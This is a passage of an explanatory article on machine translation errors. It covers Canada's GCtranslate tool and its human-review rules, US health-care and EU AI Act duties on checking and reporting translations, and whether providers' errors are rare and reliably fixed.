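ChatGPT's translation invited new teachers to dine "before they pass away", and DeepL's invited them to dine "before they were born". A general test of Chinese translation would probably not include the original Chinese phrase.

Investigating an error after the fact requires different information: the exact source text, the language the software detected, the surrounding text, the version of the system and any filter that changed the output. Pew could work out most of this because it controlled the web page, but it still needed luck to see the fault again. A person who sends a newspaper a screenshot usually has only the source and the translation. Companies also replace their systems without notice, so repeating the translation a month later may test a different system.

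### Canada's GCtranslate

Unusually, Canada's federal government develops its own translation tool and has published rules for when a person must check the output. It has to provide services in English and French. Its Translation Bureau employs professional translators, but many public servants had started pasting documents into free translation websites, which put confidential text at risk. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* described the Bureau's response in 2025, a tool that became GCtranslate.

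The Bureau trained GCtranslate on translations by its own staff, which avoids most of the faults of web-crawled text. In the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), a video for public servants, the official Zepporah Toh says that even these texts needed a lot of cleaning. She also says that her team had to deliver quickly and "did not have the time" for all the usual project procedures, meaning documents, approvals and committees. The tool therefore went into use with fewer of the government's ordinary checks, though her remark doesn't mean that the team skipped translation tests.

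The department that runs the Bureau began using the tool in June 2025, and five others joined in September. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, a slide presentation, reports that the first department averages a million words a day and that user satisfaction is above 90%. The museum experiment is a reason to be careful with the satisfaction figure, because users who need the tool to write French may not be able to tell whether the French is right.

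GCtranslate had translated more than 300 million words by June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). The government-wide rollout began on 30 April and will continue until March 2027. The government's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes it the default tool for routine internal translation. A professional translator must review "high-impact" texts, such as those for ministers or the public. Review of all other texts is strongly recommended but not required.

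The slides help staff decide which texts need a translator, based on whether an error could endanger health or safety, lead to a complaint or lawsuit, damage the government's reputation or break the language law. They list laws, Cabinet papers, contracts, health advisories and all public documents as needing professional help. Staff may use the machine alone for informal emails, invitations, personal notes and minutes of internal meetings. One slide of errors pairs "Bin" with "Poubelle", French for a rubbish bin, which would be wrong on a storage box. Amazon's Swedish shop also chose the wrong meaning of a word when it translated "rape".

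On 3 November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of translation errors in the tool's first six months, apparently counted from the start of the government-wide introduction. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a notice to staff in May, had warned that the tool might produce errors. The large number isn't surprising, because even a very good system will make thousands of errors when translating hundreds of millions of words. The severity of the errors and how many reached the public without review matter more than the total.

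Under the government's notice, departments must confirm within 90 days that they have introduced the tool, and officials will reassess the policy within two years. The notice does not require anyone to report translation errors, so it tracks adoption better than accuracy. The Bureau's translators do assess the tool's output, and publishing their results regularly would answer much of the criticism.

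Human review also depends on having enough reviewers. Toh says that in three months the tool translated four times as much as the Bureau typically handles in a year, so translators could check only a small part of it. She adds that much of this text would never have gone to the Bureau. The Bureau also plans to cut 339 jobs over five years by not replacing people who leave, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The Bureau cites falling demand for its traditional services.

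The union objects that more than 90% of federal translation is from English into French, so any decline in quality would mainly harm French speakers. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, accepts that AI can be useful but wants a qualified professional involved to avoid errors. The department replies that it will keep enough staff to meet demand and adjust the plan if demand rises. But demand is a poor measure of need, because an employee who can't see the errors in a machine translation has little reason to ask for a review.

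### Legal duties

Canada's rule applies to its own departments. The US Department of Health and Human Services went further in 2024 with a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Discharge instructions and consent forms would normally need this review.

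Wang describes a British case that shows why such a rule exists. A doctor used Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter to tell the family of two-year-old Awaab Ishak that he should go to hospital if he had trouble breathing again. Awaab later died. The coroner found that the family should have received clear instructions through an appropriate translator. This finding concerns the choice of method and does not establish that Google's translation was wrong. The American rule also concerns method. It requires a check before the patient reads the text, but does not require anyone to report errors to a public register afterwards.

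The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Most of the translation errors in the news fall well short of this, since an obscene name or a false death notice causes embarrassment and confusion but rarely such harm.

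General translation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses either. The list includes certain systems for policing, asylum and courts, but the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can fall outside the high-risk category. The translation of "good morning" led to a man's arrest, but it came from an ordinary Facebook feature, not a system sold to the police. If the same thing happened in the EU, Facebook would probably have no duty to report it under the high-risk rules.

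Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. That duty could cover an LLM that also translates, but again only if the error led to serious harm. EU law therefore imposes no general duty to report offensive or invented translations.

### Are errors rare and quickly fixed?

Providers can reasonably argue that single errors are weak evidence of how well their services work overall. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) cites Google's figure of about a trillion words translated a month for more than a billion users. News outlets have reported a few dozen errors in a decade. Most of the insulting translations disappeared within days, and when staff at Google or Facebook investigated a complaint, they could often reproduce the error and stop it. Independent researchers also find that invented sentences are rare in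 well-resourced languages. Publishing a full report on each bad translation would take time away from improving the system, and details about how suggestions or filters work could help people manipulate it.

At this scale, however, even a low error rate would produce many incidents. If an average sentence has 20 words, a trillion words a month is 50 billion sentences. No provider publishes how often its translations contain invented insults, but if only one sentence in a million did, users would receive 50,000 a month, and newspapers would report almost none of them.

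Even the total is uncertain. Ten years earlier, Google reported more than 100 billion words a day, or about three trillion a month. The newer figure is much lower, probably because the two measure different things, since people are unlikely to be translating so much less with the service now.

Critics also argue that nobody is clearly responsible when a translation does harm. Wang finds the question of responsibility unsettled, while the companies protect themselves with disclaimers. He cites a British survey of 2,520 public service professionals, in which at least a third had used machine translation at work and 72% of all respondents said it had never come up in workplace training. Disclaimers do little for a patient who receives a translated message from a nurse and has never seen the terms of use.

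Wang's claim that guidelines on proper use hardly exist is weaker. It rests on two Google searches for one phrase, in March 2024 and May 2025. The American health rule already existed by the second search. Canada's Translation Bureau also sets conditions for using these tools in *Using new language technologies and machine translation*: the text must not be confidential or specialised, errors must have no consequences, and a professional must revise the translation before anyone distributes it. Many of the people who need such guidance, however, have never received it.

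The critics' strongest evidence is the incomplete repairs, especially the one in Kannada. These cases show that a company's announcement is not enough to establish that a repair worked, though they don't prove that most repairs fail. Orie could check Meta's claim because the post was public and stayed online. When the error is in a private message, only the people in the conversation can repeat the test, and they may not know there is anything to check.
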